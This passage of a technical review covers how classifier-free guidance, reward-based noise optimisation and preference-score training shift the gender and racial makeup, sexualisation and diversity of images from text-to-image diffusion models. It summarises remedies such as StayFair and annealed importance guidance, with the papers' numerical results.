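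Shifting the null prompt towards "male" moved the turning points to 52% and 50%. The difference between male and female amplification shrank from 3.8 to 0.3 points on SD3, but only from 8.2 to 4.7 on FLUX.2, so something else contributes to that model's difference.

A simpler experiment separates the effect of guidance from that of the model. Kim and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green, with the share of red rising from 20% for one digit to 80% for another. Without guidance, the model reproduced these shares to within about 2 points. Guidance widened the differences between digits, with about two thirds of the change occurring between the two lowest guidance strengths. When they guided the same diffusion model with a classifier trained on data with the colours reversed, the shares moved in the opposite direction.

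### Model bias and guidance bias

Kim and colleagues split a group's total bias into two parts:

total bias = (share at λ − share at the reference strength) + (share at the reference strength − target share)

The first bracket is guidance bias and the second is model bias. Suppose the target is 50% women and a developer has adjusted a model to produce 48% at the reference strength. If a user raises the strength and the share falls to 35%, the total bias is −15 points, with −13 from guidance and −2 from the model.

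The split depends on the reference strength, because any drift between no guidance and that strength counts as model bias, even though guidance caused it. The two terms therefore help describe what happens when a user changes the setting, but they do not fully separate the causes.

A model can be fair at one guidance strength and unfair at another because existing remedies correct the combined effect of the model and a single strength. One remedy, which Kim and colleagues call FT, generates pictures, classifies them and adjusts the model's weights when group shares miss the target. Another, Unified Concept Editing (UCE), edits the layers that connect the text to the picture. With either method, changing the guidance strength upsets the balance between groups.

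The tests used SD1.5 with a reference strength of λ = 6.5. Each range below is the highest share of women minus the lowest across the five strengths, averaged over occupations.

| Version of SD1.5 | UCE (points) | FT (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted at λ = 6.5 only | 13.2 | 19.3 |
| Adjusted at randomly varying strengths | 13.7 | 12.0 |
| A separate model for each strength | 30.6 | 17.9 |
| Adjusted at λ = 6.5, then corrected guidance | 7.6 | 9.4 |

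Separate models did badly because each had its own leftover bias, sometimes in opposite directions. Random guidance strengths helped FT but raised its average bias from 14.1 to 16.5 points. Correcting the guidance itself, a method Kim and colleagues call StayFair, gave the narrowest range in both cases.

### When group shares stay fixed

StayFair relies on a condition that keeps each group's share fixed as guidance rises. Let f be the guidance signal for a picture, such as a classifier's probability that the picture shows an engineer. Tilting with guidance strength λ multiplies each picture's probability by f^λ, so it multiplies each group's share by that group's average of f^λ. If f has the same distribution in every group, these averages are equal at every λ, so the shares do not change.

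Suppose a model draws 70% of engineers as men and 30% as women, and in each group half the pictures have f = 0.9 and half have f = 0.6. Guidance then multiplies the weight of each group by the same factor, (0.9^λ + 0.6^λ) / 2, so the split stays at 70 to 30.

Equal averages of f are not enough. Suppose half of the men's pictures have f = 0.9 and half have 0.5, while all of the women's have 0.7. The average is 0.7 for both, but strong guidance favours the men's best pictures:

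| Strength λ | Share of women, same distribution of f | Share of women, same average only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 30% | 18.8% |
| 10 | 30% | 6.5% |

The condition preserves the base model's split, even if it is unfair. The proof also concerns the tilted distribution, and guidance does not sample exactly from that distribution. Kim and colleagues prove that the shares in the actual outputs also stay fixed when the data follow a bell curve and the logarithm of f is linear in the picture. For real networks, they treat the condition as an approximate guide.

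### Retraining the classifier

With classifier guidance, a developer can train the classifier to meet the condition. StayFair adds a term to the usual training loss that penalizes differences between the groups' distributions of f. To calculate this penalty, it pairs pictures from the two groups that have similar outputs and similar noise levels, then averages the remaining gaps in output. This requires gender labels for the training pictures.

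Kim and colleagues tested it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. They requested smiling and blond hair, and varied λ from 0 to 13. For comparison, they used a classifier trained on equally weighted groups and another trained to do well on the group it handled worst.

| Classifier | Range, smiling (points) | Range, blond hair (points) | FID, smiling | FID, blond hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
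| Ordinary | 20.6 | 39.2 | 17.99 | 22.70 |
| Equally weighted groups | 11.0 | 32.9 | 16.96 | 20.05 |
| Worst-group training | 11.9 | 29.2 | 17.50 | 22.29 |
| StayFair | 3.5 | 12.4 | 16.66 | 19.68 |

Image quality apparently improved, but Kim and colleagues computed FID against real photographs resampled to the target gender shares, so part of the gain may come from the fairer shares.

The ranges also overstate the harm from strong guidance. The base model takes no label, so at λ = 0 it produces random faces, and at λ = 1 it should reproduce the gender split among blond people in the data, most of whom are women. Some of the 39.2 points is therefore the expected result of asking for blond hair. StayFair keeps the gender split near that of random faces, so it avoids the exaggeration but also departs from the split among blond people in the data.

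### Shifting the null prompt

Classifier-free guidance has no classifier to retrain, so StayFair changes the null prompt:

new null prompt = null prompt + α · (direction from "female" to "male")

These are embeddings, and the direction has a fixed length. A positive α makes the null prompt more male. Guidance pushes away from the null prompt, so the pictures become more female. The best α differs between occupations, so the program tries several values and chooses one that keeps the shares steady.

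| Model | Worst distance from 50%, ordinary | With StayFair | PickScore, ordinary | With StayFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5 | 32.5 | 30.8 | 19.99 | 19.96 |
| SD3 | 43.0 | 36.6 | 20.29 | 20.23 |
| FLUX.2 | 44.3 | 36.0 | 21.15 | 21.18 |

On FLUX.2, the range fell from 15.9 to 8.4 points, while the preference score PickScore and the match between picture and prompt hardly changed. Preference scores can carry demographic biases of their own. For race, the method reduced the largest shift on SD3 from 20.2 to 16.0 points.

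Searching for α requires generating many pictures per prompt. A shortcut generates only ten, five at the lowest strength and five at the highest, then looks up a value that worked for similar prompts. Over all four wordings on SD3, the range was 9.9 points with ordinary guidance, 8.6 with the shortcut and 7.8 with the full search. With so few pictures, the lookup sometimes gave α the wrong sign, which can make the bias worse.

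The full search reduced SD3's average distance from an equal gender split only from 38.8 points to 34.4, so the average occupation was still about 84% one gender. Most of the imbalance was already present under weak guidance, and holding the shares steady as guidance rises doesn't remove it.

Assigning a gender to each picture gets much closer to an equal split. Kim and colleagues tested two such methods on SD1.5. Fair Diffusion adds a second guidance signal for the assigned gender. *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) found that starting noises leading to minority attributes cluster in certain regions, and its method, weak guidance, steers the noise towards them. Average bias was 5.4 points with Fair Diffusion and 6.6 with weak guidance. Fair Diffusion became less effective at high guidance strengths, where the text prompt outweighed its signal, and weak guidance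 failed at low strengths. Adding StayFair reduced the averages to 3.8 and 2.9 points respectively, but the pictures matched the prompt slightly less well.

### Auditing many guidance strengths

Because these shares change with guidance, a fairness audit at one setting can miss a problem at another. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tried to reduce the computation needed to audit across settings. For each prompt, they ran SD1.5 at six guidance settings and used CLIP, a network that matches pictures to captions, to score the unfinished picture's masculinity from 0 to 1 at every step. They then trained a small network to predict how this score develops, which can simulate the final score at other guidance strengths without generating a picture.

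One simulation took 0.26 seconds and generating one real picture took 5.04, so the simulation was 19.4 times as fast. But preparing the simulations took 1,000 full generations at each of six settings, or 6,000 per prompt, while a direct audit with 1,000 pictures at each of eight strengths would take 8,000. The method saves a lot of computing time only if an auditor tests many more settings.

Rahman and colleagues compared simulated scores with real ones for three prompts at eight strengths that the small network had not been trained on. In 18 of the 24 cases, the difference was within the range expected from sampling noise. They then estimated the largest gap between the average score and 0.5 across strengths, and counted a gap above 0.10 as a violation.

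| Prompt | Largest gap, ordinary SD1.5 | With StayFair | Verdict for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.37–0.47 | 0.16–0.26 | Violation |
| Librarian | 0.41–0.51 | 0.34–0.44 | Violation |
| Scientist | 0.07–0.17 | 0.04–0.14 | Inconclusive |

StayFair helped considerably with lawyers but only a little with librarians, who remained mostly women. These intervals account for sampling noise but not for simulation error, which reached 0.093 for the scientist prompt at the highest strength. That error is nearly as large as the tolerance, so a borderline verdict would need to be confirmed with real pictures.

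### Steering towards rare pictures

Guidance can also favour rare pictures. In *Don't Play Favorites*, Um, Lee and Ye (2023) call their method minority guidance, using "minority" to mean any unusual picture, such as a face with glasses or a hat. To measure rarity, they add heavy noise to a picture, have the diffusion model remove it in one step, and compare the result with the original. The model restores common faces mostly intact but tends to lose unusual features. They sort the training pictures into levels of rarity, train a classifier to recognise the levels in noisy pictures, and use it to guide generation towards the rarest.

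The outputs were compared with the most unusual real pictures in each collection. On CelebA, FID improved from 75.05 to 26.98 and recall rose from 0.23 to 0.34, while precision fell from 0.97 to 0.89. On brain scans, where the rare cases show degenerative disease, recall rose from 0.37 to 0.47 and precision from 0.82 to 0.84. On bedrooms, recall fell from 0.16 to 0.10 even though FID improved, so a reward for rarity can still produce a narrow set of pictures.

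Training the classifier takes a lot of computation for large collections, and Um and colleagues warn that the same method could suppress rare pictures if someone aimed it at the most common level.

In *Minority-Focused Text-to-Image Generation via Prompt Optimization*, Um and Ye (2024) did not use a classifier. Their program adds an artificial word to the prompt and adjusts its embedding during generation to make the picture less likely under the original prompt. Some subjects in their examples became older or had darker skin, but Um and Ye did not measure the share of each group. On SD1.5, PickScore fell from 21.48 to 21.31 and precision from 0.591 to 0.567. Recall also fell, from 0.633 to 0.623, so the pictures did not cover more of the real ones even though they were more unusual.

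Rewarding rarity gives no control over the gender split, because a picture can be rare without showing an underrepresented group. For example, a female nurse in a strange hat may count as more unusual than a male nurse in an ordinary pose.

### Labels and target shares

All of these group shares depend on how a classifier labels faces. In their tests on occupations, Kim and colleagues used CLIP to label each picture "male person" or "female person" and discarded pictures where its confidence was below 0.7. The two labels leave out non-binary people, and CLIP may mislabel others. Discarding low-confidence pictures could also distort the measured drift. If strong guidance makes faces more stereotypical, more of them will pass the threshold, and the pictures counted at different strengths will not be fully comparable. For race, CLIP had to assign every face to one of the four groups, however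 low its confidence.

The range across guidance strengths does not require a target share, because it compares a model with itself. Total bias does require one, and choosing it is a value judgement. In the US workforce figures that Kim and colleagues use, 87.3% of nurses are women. A model that matched this figure would have no bias relative to the workforce but a bias of 37.3 percentage points relative to an equal split, which would fail an audit with the tolerance that Rahman and colleagues chose. Pictures that match the workforce are realistic but repeat its imbalances, while an equal split misstates who does the job now.

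Keeping the shares constant is also a choice. Stronger guidance brought the share of women closer to half for some occupations, and a correction that prevents any change in the shares would also prevent that improvement.

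## Optimising a picture's starting noise for a preference score

Guidance can shift the gender balance of portraits without any model of what people like. Preference scores do model what people like, and people's choices between pictures may partly depend on who is in them. Researchers can test for this by keeping an image generator fixed, changing only its starting noise until the score rises, and checking whether the person in the picture changes.

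### Gradient ascent on the noise

Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024) introduced this technique, reward-based noise optimization, in *ReNO*. It uses one-step generators, which developers train to imitate a slower diffusion model and which turn noise into a finished picture in a single pass. For a given prompt, the noise ε then completely determines the picture. The program generates the picture, scores it, works out which small change to the noise would raise the score fastest, and repeats the update

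new ε = ε + η · gradient of [ K(ε) + λ · reward(picture from ε) ]

where η is the step size and λ is the strength. With several rewards, the last term becomes a weighted sum.

Optimising the noise is practical because the generator uses a single pass. In a generator with dozens of steps, the gradient has to travel back through all of them and tends to explode or vanish. Earlier methods of this kind needed 10 to 40 minutes per picture, while ReNO needs 20 to 50 seconds.

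K is a regulariser, a term that keeps the noise similar to what the generator met in training:

K(ε) = (d − 1) · log‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖² / 2

Here d is how many numbers the noise contains, and ‖ε‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of their squares. K is highest when the length is √(d − 1). For noise with 16,384 numbers, that is about 128, and nearly all random noise with that many numbers has a length close to this. Without K, the updates could lead to noise that the generator can't handle, and to broken pictures that happen to score well.

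But K depends only on the length of the noise, not its direction. If one starting noise gives a Black doctor and another of the same length gives a White doctor, K is the same for both. The regulariser therefore helps keep pictures realistic but does nothing to preserve who is in them. ReNO also climbs towards a high score from each starting point instead of sampling from the reward-tilted distribution. A limit on the number of steps helps keep it from climbing too far.

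Eyring and colleagues stopped optimising the noise after 50 steps and combined four rewards (PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward and CLIP), because a picture that scores well through one reward model's flaws is less likely to score well on all four. Paid raters preferred pictures from the one-step generator SD-Turbo made with this method, ReNO, to those made without it 77% of the time.

Variety also increased. Over 50 starting noises per prompt, the average similarity between embeddings fell from 0.77 to 0.71 for SD-Turbo and from 0.84 to 0.76 for the larger SDXL-Turbo. One-step generators produce little variety compared with the slower models they imitate, and ReNO made up part of the difference. This is evidence against a general rule that optimising for a reward makes pictures more alike, though this measure would not show whether the people in the pictures had become more uniform.

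### Changes of race and gender

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked at the people in the generated pictures. They ran ReNO on three one-step generators, SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and PixArt-α DMD, optimising one reward at a time for 100 steps. This is a harder push than the original recipe of four rewards and 50 steps.

Each prompt named one of 15 occupations but no race or gender, as in "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". (Eight of the templates have a slot for "her" or "his", so some prompts may have hinted at gender.) One-step generators rarely produce some groups from neutral prompts, so the team first made reference pictures from explicit prompts such as "a photo of an Asian female doctor", then adjusted the starting noise until the neutral prompt gave a similar picture. This worked better for some groups than for others. Of the 1,800 starting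 pictures, a classifier labelled 1,114 White, 461 Black, 147 Asian and 78 Latino.

Besides HPS, ImageReward, PickScore and CLIP, the experiments included an aesthetic score, which rates a picture's appearance without using the prompt. They also included a control, because any change to the noise might alter a face. The control, Incompression, is a formula based on the amount of fine detail in a picture. The main text describes it as rewarding detail and the supplement as penalising it. Either way, it was not trained on data, so it has not learned any preference about people.

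| Reward | Black pictures that became White | Female pictures that became male | White share of all pictures | Female share of all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | – | – | 61.9% | 48.5% |
| HPS | 86.1% | 16.2% | 94.8% | 47.2% |
| ImageReward | 80.5% | 38.6% | 90.1% | 34.7% |
| CLIP | 32.8% | 25.8% | 66.8% | 42.9% |
| PickScore | 8.0% | 11.1% | 54.1% | 49.2% |
| Aesthetic score | 5.7% | 8.3% | 43.8% | 47.8% |
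| Incompression (control) | 10.4% | 8.8% | 61.2% | 45.8% |

The first two columns come from Magid and colleagues, who round the 38.6% up to "more than 39%" in their summary. The last two columns are calculated from their transition rates and group sizes.

Optimising for HPS or ImageReward nearly eliminated the smaller groups. The share of pictures showing Black people fell from 26% to 3% with HPS and 4% with ImageReward, and none of the pictures that originally showed Asian people still did after optimisation with HPS. Optimising for PickScore or the aesthetic score instead turned many White subjects into Black ones, raising the Black share to about 35% and 34% respectively.

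The control also changed some faces, but the changes in race largely cancelled out, so the White share barely moved. The generators and the classifier together therefore account for roughly 10 of the 86 percentage points with HPS, and the reward accounts for most of the rest. PickScore's 8.0% is below the control's figure, so there is no sign that this reward turns Black subjects White. With ImageReward, the change from female to male was 39 points, about 30 points more than in the control.

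The control may understate how much the generators contribute to the drift, because a reward based on fine detail probably changes the content of a picture less than HPS does. Magid and colleagues also ran the rewards in reverse, lowering the score instead of raising it. If any strong push made a generator return to the White subjects it usually produces, the reversed rewards should have had the same effect. Reversed HPS turned 24% of Black subjects White, and reversed ImageReward turned 21%. These shares are higher than for the reversed control (8%) but far lower than when the scores were raised (86% and 81%). Reversed HPS also changed 31% of White subjects to another group, compared with 1% when the score was raised. So a strong push in any direction probably explains some of the drift, but the reward's direction explains most of it.

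### Sexualised pictures

Optimising for PickScore caused the largest rise in sexualised pictures, though it had little effect on gender and lowered the overall White share. The prompts for this test did specify gender, and often race and an everyday activity such as holding a book or riding a bike. A classifier sorted the pictures into four levels, and Magid and colleagues counted everything above "neutral" as not safe for work.

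Optimising for PickScore raised the rate of such pictures by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The paper writes these figures with a percent sign, but each is the rate after optimisation minus the rate before. The largest increase for any combination of generator and reward was 25 points, for PixArt-α DMD with PickScore. The share of the visible body that was bare skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

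The classifier may flag women more readily than men in similar clothes, which would widen the gap. But the skin measure, which does not rely on that classifier, shows a gap of about the same size. An auditor who checked only race and gender would have judged PickScore fairly harmless.

### Scores for matched pictures

To find out why the faces changed, Magid and colleagues scored existing pictures without optimising anything. They used three collections of matched sets, in which the pictures differ mainly in the subject's race or gender, and paired them with prompts about occupations or character traits. For each prompt, they fitted

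score ≈ β₀ + β₁ · race + β₂ · gender + β₃ · (race × gender)

If a reward measured only quality and fit to the prompt, β₁, β₂ and β₃ should be close to zero for matched pictures, but many were not. HPS and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest and Asian subjects lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person". VQAScore, a reward that uses a question-answering model's probability that the picture shows the text, instead ranked White subjects above Black ones for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones.

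Gender affected scores most in prompts that named a job. On average across the rewards, these made up 27 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps. The gaps correlated with US employment statistics, with men tending to score higher for jobs that mostly men do and women for jobs that mostly women do. However, men also scored higher in a substantial number of majority-female occupations, while women did not score higher in majority-male ones.

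The gaps were smaller in pictures with uniforms and workplaces than in plain portraits. A reward model probably relies more on gender when little else in the picture shows that a person is, say, a nurse. It seems to have learned to associate jobs with certain kinds of people, which can raise the score for a "typical" picture even if nobody who made the training choices cared about the subject's gender.

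### Attractive faces

People's choices can also introduce a bias directly. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 participants to rank pictures of faces. They told the participants that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, participants tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive, even when asked about image quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference.

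They then edited 40 features of 100 faces, one at a time, and scored the results. Attractiveness was the feature that correlated most strongly with HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64) and two other preference scores. It came fourth for ImageReward (0.30), possibly because the instructions to ImageReward's annotators emphasised fidelity, fit to the prompt and harmlessness. CLIP, which was not trained on preferences, showed no such pattern.

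This bias can override the prompt. Mannering and colleagues ran ReNO for 20 steps with HPSv2.1 on the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". Predicted attractiveness, on a 0–1 scale, rose from 0.15 to 0.87 for PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo. The pictures thus moved away from the request as the preference score rose. In another test of 300 pictures, 61 faces changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger.

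As a remedy, they add a small correction to the score:

corrected score = score + β₀ · attractiveness + β₁

They choose the two constants so that the corrected score stays close to the original but contains as little information about attractiveness as possible. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3 from 0.33 to 0.09. The test used finished pictures, so it did not show whether steering with the corrected score would keep faces from changing. A linear correction may fail once an optimiser starts to exploit it.

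### Rewards that favour different groups

HPSv2.1 made faces more female, while ImageReward made them more male. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, which traces gender bias from preference data through reward models to video generators. They scored pictures of men and women doing the same 42 activities, then trained a video generator on each reward. They also built two reward models, one from pairs in which the preferred picture always showed a man, and the other from pairs in which it always showed a woman.

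| Reward | Average score gap, men minus women (standard deviations) | Men in the videos after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Built to prefer men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Built to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% |

The last two rows are the best evidence that the preference data can cause the shift, because the two reward models differ only in which gender the labels favour. A biased reward can also improve the balance. The base model drew nine men for every woman, and the rewards that favour women brought the ratio closer to equal.

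The size of the score gap does not reliably predict how much the videos change. HPSv2.1 scores women only slightly higher, yet it shifted the videos more than the reward built to score women higher.

Race is even harder to predict from scores. On Cai and colleagues' measure, HPSv2.0 and HPSv2.1 both score White people slightly below average, while Magid and colleagues found that HPS ranks them highest. The two teams used different pictures and prompts, and Magid and colleagues label their reward only "HPS", so the versions may differ too.

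Their results for generated people agree better. When the prompt said only "a person", the base video model showed about 89% White, 8% Middle Eastern, 2% East Asian and 1% Black people. After training on either version of HPS, the videos contained no recognisable Black or East Asian people at all. PickScore left the White share at about 88% and slightly increased the Black share. (These percentages assume that the published scores measure each group against an equal split among the groups that appeared, because only then do they add up to 100%.)

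Preference scores therefore have no common direction of bias. The direction can change between two versions of the same reward, and the outcome also depends on the generator and the prompts. But the rewards all give different scores to different groups, and nothing in ReNO's objective keeps the groups' shares fixed. Shares stay fixed under a reward tilt if the score has the same distribution in every group, but none of these audits found a preference score that comes close to this for every attribute tested. To find out how a particular score affects a particular generator, a developer has to run the two together and count the groups in the resulting images, preferably with a control.

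### Classifier errors and one-step generators

All these counts rely on automatic labels. Magid and colleagues averaged the CLIP embeddings of real portraits for each of eight combinations of self-reported race and gender, then gave each generated picture the label of the nearest average. Race and gender are not visual categories, so the labels describe at most a person's appearance as measured by the classifier. They are least reliable for Latino subjects, a third of whom had their label change to White even with the control.

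HPS and PickScore are modified versions of CLIP, and the classifier also uses CLIP, so optimisation might change features that CLIP responds to without changing how the person in the picture looks to people. But ImageReward is built on a different network, BLIP, and optimising for it produced almost the same racial drift as optimising for HPS. The paper's example pictures also show obvious changes in skin tone and gender.

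Cai and colleagues checked their labels, which came from three vision-language models, against human annotators on 400 videos. The labels matched the human majority 99% of the time for gender and 83% for ethnicity. Ethnicity errors at this rate could hide or create small differences, but could not produce a drop from 26% Black subjects to 3%.

One-step generators may exaggerate the effect, since they have less variety than the models they imitate and may have biases of their own. The video generator in the previous comparison was also distilled to need few steps. Mannering and colleagues provide some evidence from a slower model, a 2020-style diffusion model of celebrity faces that they trained on PickScore. They generated the same 1,000 faces before and after training, using 50 steps for each. The faces became younger and more female, and non-White faces commonly became White. In the one-step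 audit, PickScore also turned some non-White subjects White, but more White subjects changed to other groups, so the White share fell overall.

The audit's starting noises were also unusual, because the researchers had searched for noise that would produce a given group from a neutral prompt. Such noise may be less stable than ordinary random noise, so the drift rates don't show how often an ordinary user would see a face change. A user whose generator already draws nearly every doctor as White would rarely see optimising for HPS change a doctor's race, because few of the doctors would be non-White to begin with.

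## Image generators steered or trained by preference scores

ReNO searches for starting noise that leads to a higher preference score. Other methods use the score to guide every step of generation or to train the generator. If guidance and training both reached the reward-tilted distribution exactly, they would produce the same distribution of pictures at the same λ and lose the same amount of variety. In practice both only approximate it, so the loss may differ.

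### Adding the reward's gradient

In the notation of Jeon and Kim, z is the noisy picture at noise level t, v is the direction from clean to noisy that the network predicts, and t′ is the next, lower noise level. A guided step then has three parts:

predicted clean picture = z − t · v

g = gradient of reward(predicted clean picture) with respect to z

new z = z + (t′ − t) · v + λ · g

At λ = 0, the last line is an ordinary step. Computing g is slow because the predicted clean picture depends on the network's output, so each computation has to backpropagate through the whole generator.

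RadAG, Jeon and Kim's own method, avoids most of that work. It changes the attention weights in one late block of the network, which set how strongly each part of the picture draws on the others, in the direction that lowers the reward. The program then moves away from the resulting worse prediction, much as classifier-free guidance moves away from the prediction made without a prompt.

On 5,000 captions with the generator FLUX.2-klein-4B, RadAG raised the average PickScore from 22.89 to 25.29, while three older gradient methods reached between 23.03 and 24.95. ImageReward rose from 1.07 to 1.20 and HPSv2 from 0.296 to 0.321. Neither score was used to steer the pictures, so RadAG probably did more than exploit a flaw in PickScore. But all three scores are based on people's choices and may favour the same style. The main comparison does not measure diversity, and it uses only one starting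 noise per caption, so it could not show whether pictures for the same caption became more alike.

Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *Steepest Guidance*. The theoretically correct push at each step follows the gradient of

log of the average of exp(λ × final reward)

where the average runs over all the ways the half-made picture could turn out. With a handful of samples, estimates of this are biased, because the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. Steepest guidance follows the gradient of λ times the average final reward instead, which a program can estimate without that bias if it can sample the possible endings exactly.

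The two pushes nearly agree when λ is small but can differ a lot when it is large. Suppose one half-made picture is certain to finish with a reward of 0.5, while another is equally likely to finish with 0 or 1. Steepest guidance gives both the same value. At λ = 10, the correct formula gives the second the same value as a certain reward of 0.93. Steepest guidance therefore does not target the reward-tilted distribution. In a test with numbers in two equal clusters and a reward for positive ones, its samples fell in the right cluster, but their distribution had the wrong shape. Adding a penalty for leaving the base model brought the shape close to the correct one.

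With FLUX.1 and the prompt "A portrait photo of a golden-yellow lion", the steepest guidance raised the average ImageReward from 0.05 to 1.66 and the average PickScore from 21.45 to 22.62. Takakura and colleagues generated 32 pictures for each setting, enough to measure diversity, but reported only the mean and spread of the rewards. They measured diversity in another experiment, as the mean pairwise distance between embeddings, but there it was the reward itself. That experiment shows that guidance towards diversity can increase it, but not how guidance towards a preference score affects it.

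In ReNO, which is still the most direct measurement of a preference score applied without training, pictures from one-step generators became slightly more varied. Gradient guidance is similar in that each run starts from its own noise and follows the reward uphill, so different runs may end at different peaks. Exact tilting with a large λ would leave only the highest peak.

### Copying the promising pictures

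Particle steering works without a gradient. The program generates several pictures in parallel, pauses partway, predicts how each will look when finished and scores the prediction. Each partial picture, or particle, gets a weight of exp(λ × reward). The program then draws a new set of particles from the old ones in proportion to these weights, so high-scoring particles tend to be copied and low-scoring ones tend to be dropped. Generation then continues with fresh noise. At later pauses, the weight uses only the change in predicted reward since the previous pause, so that no reward counts twice. For example, a particle whose predicted reward goes from 0.6 to 0.9 gets exp(0.6λ) and then exp(0.3λ), which multiply to exp(0.9λ).

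Feynman–Kac steering and DAS, a method from 2025, belong to this family. Jeon and Kim group them with other methods that search over candidates, which need more computation as the number of candidates grows.

The effective number of particles shows how much variety a round of resampling puts at risk:

effective number = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

It equals the number of particles when all weights are equal, and 1 when one particle has all the weight. The table below shows the results for four particles with rewards of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The last column is the average number of different original particles left after four random draws.

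| Strength λ | Effective number | Originals left, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 2.73 |
| 5 | 3.11 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 2.09 | 2.07 |
| 20 | 1.31 | 1.46 |
| 50 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

At λ = 50, the four finished pictures almost always come from the same partial picture. If it is copied early, before the composition is settled, the copies can still diverge as new noise is added, but copies made late differ only in small details.

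In the first row, the weights are equal, but random draws still pick some particles more than once and miss others, so on average only 2.73 of the four survive. This loss comes from resampling a small batch, since equal rewards don't reduce the diversity of the reward-tilted distribution itself. Programs therefore often skip resampling while the effective number is high. Someone who wants four different pictures can also make four separate runs and keep one picture from each, which takes four times the computation.

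### Training without a penalty

Without a penalty, the generator with the highest average reward draws only the single best-scoring picture, because adding any other picture lowers the average.

In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) use this result to dispute an earlier view that collapse comes from faults in the reward. A better reward, or a randomly perturbed one, would still have a highest-scoring picture. But the word "inevitable" in their lemma is slightly too strong. If several pictures tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them is equally good. Real training runs also stop long before they reach the optimum.

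Still, real training runs go a long way in that direction. Jena and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL with DRaFT, which changes the weights by following the gradient of the reward back through the last step of generation. After training on PickScore, SDXL produced nearly the same pose and setting from six starting noises that had previously given varied pictures of an astronaut on a rainbow unicorn.

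The usual remedy for lost diversity is a KL penalty. The divergence between a diffusion model's finished pictures has no simple formula, so the penalty is instead the squared difference between the trained and base models' predictions, summed over the denoising steps. The best weight for this penalty was about 0.1 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 10 for SDXL, and the smaller model broke down at weights that suited the larger one. Each weight needs its own training run, which takes 32 GPU-hours.

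### Mixing the base model back in

A penalty of this kind acts equally on all steps. Jena and colleagues conclude that the early steps, which settle the composition, need the most protection. Their method, annealed importance guidance, leaves the trained model as it is and mixes in the base model during generation:

direction used = γ(t) · base model's direction + (1 − γ(t)) · trained model's direction

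γ falls from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the finished picture. If γ(t) = t, for example, the base model supplies 90% of the direction at t = 0.9 and 10% at t = 0.1. The base model thus chooses what kind of picture to make, and the trained model polishes it. This is the same logic as switching off classifier-free guidance at high noise, which restored variety on ImageNet.

They compared it with KL penalties and with a shortcut that shrinks the weight changes from training by a constant factor. To measure coverage, they generated 50 pictures for each of 40 prompts and calculated recall and FID against the base model's pictures. They also used a spectral distance, which compares only how widely the embeddings spread along their main directions. If training turned all the photographs into paintings that were just as varied, FID would be large but the spectral distance could be close to zero.

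Annealed importance guidance gave the best trade-off between reward and these measures for both generators. Shrinking the weights did about as well on FID but had lower recall, especially with SDXL. In a study with more than 1,500 votes, 36 participants also found the mixed pictures more diverse and of higher quality than those from the trained model alone. The study did not compare the mixed pictures with those from a well-tuned KL penalty, so the case against the penalty depends on the automatic measures.

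A practical advantage is that users can change γ without training again. The price is a prediction from both models at most steps.

### Faces, styles, layouts and tones

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined what training on a preference score removes in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. They built DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts in four equal groups, with one measure for each group:

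- Identity Divergence Score (IDS): the average similarity between embeddings of the faces in portraits. Lower is better.
- Artistic Style Coverage (ASC): how many different real paintings turn up as the nearest match to a generated one, corrected for the number of samples and divided by the same figure for a second set of real paintings.
- Spatial Dispersion Index (SDI): one minus the average overlap between the positions of objects in pictures from the same prompt.
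- Photographic Variance Score (PVS): the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast, added together.

Only SDI compares pictures from the same prompt. The prompts for the other three measures specify the features that should vary, such as an elderly South Asian woman with arched eyebrows or a fire hydrant in the Rococo style. A poor result on these measures (a high IDS, or a low ASC or PVS) therefore suggests that the generator no longer produces the different things people request, which is arguably worse than producing similar pictures when the prompt leaves the details open.

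The base model was FLUX.1, and the two main training methods, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, are versions of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO generates a group of pictures for one prompt, scores each by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average, and makes the pictures with above-average rewards more likely. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, small differences in reward can count as much as large ones. In a group of two, rewards of 0.80 and 0.81 give the same scores as rewards of 0.1 and 0.9.

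| Model | Trained on | HPSv2.1 | IDS (lower is better) | ASC | SDI | PVS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | – | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | HPSv2.1 | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | HPSv2.1 | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| DanceGRPO | HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.333 | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 |
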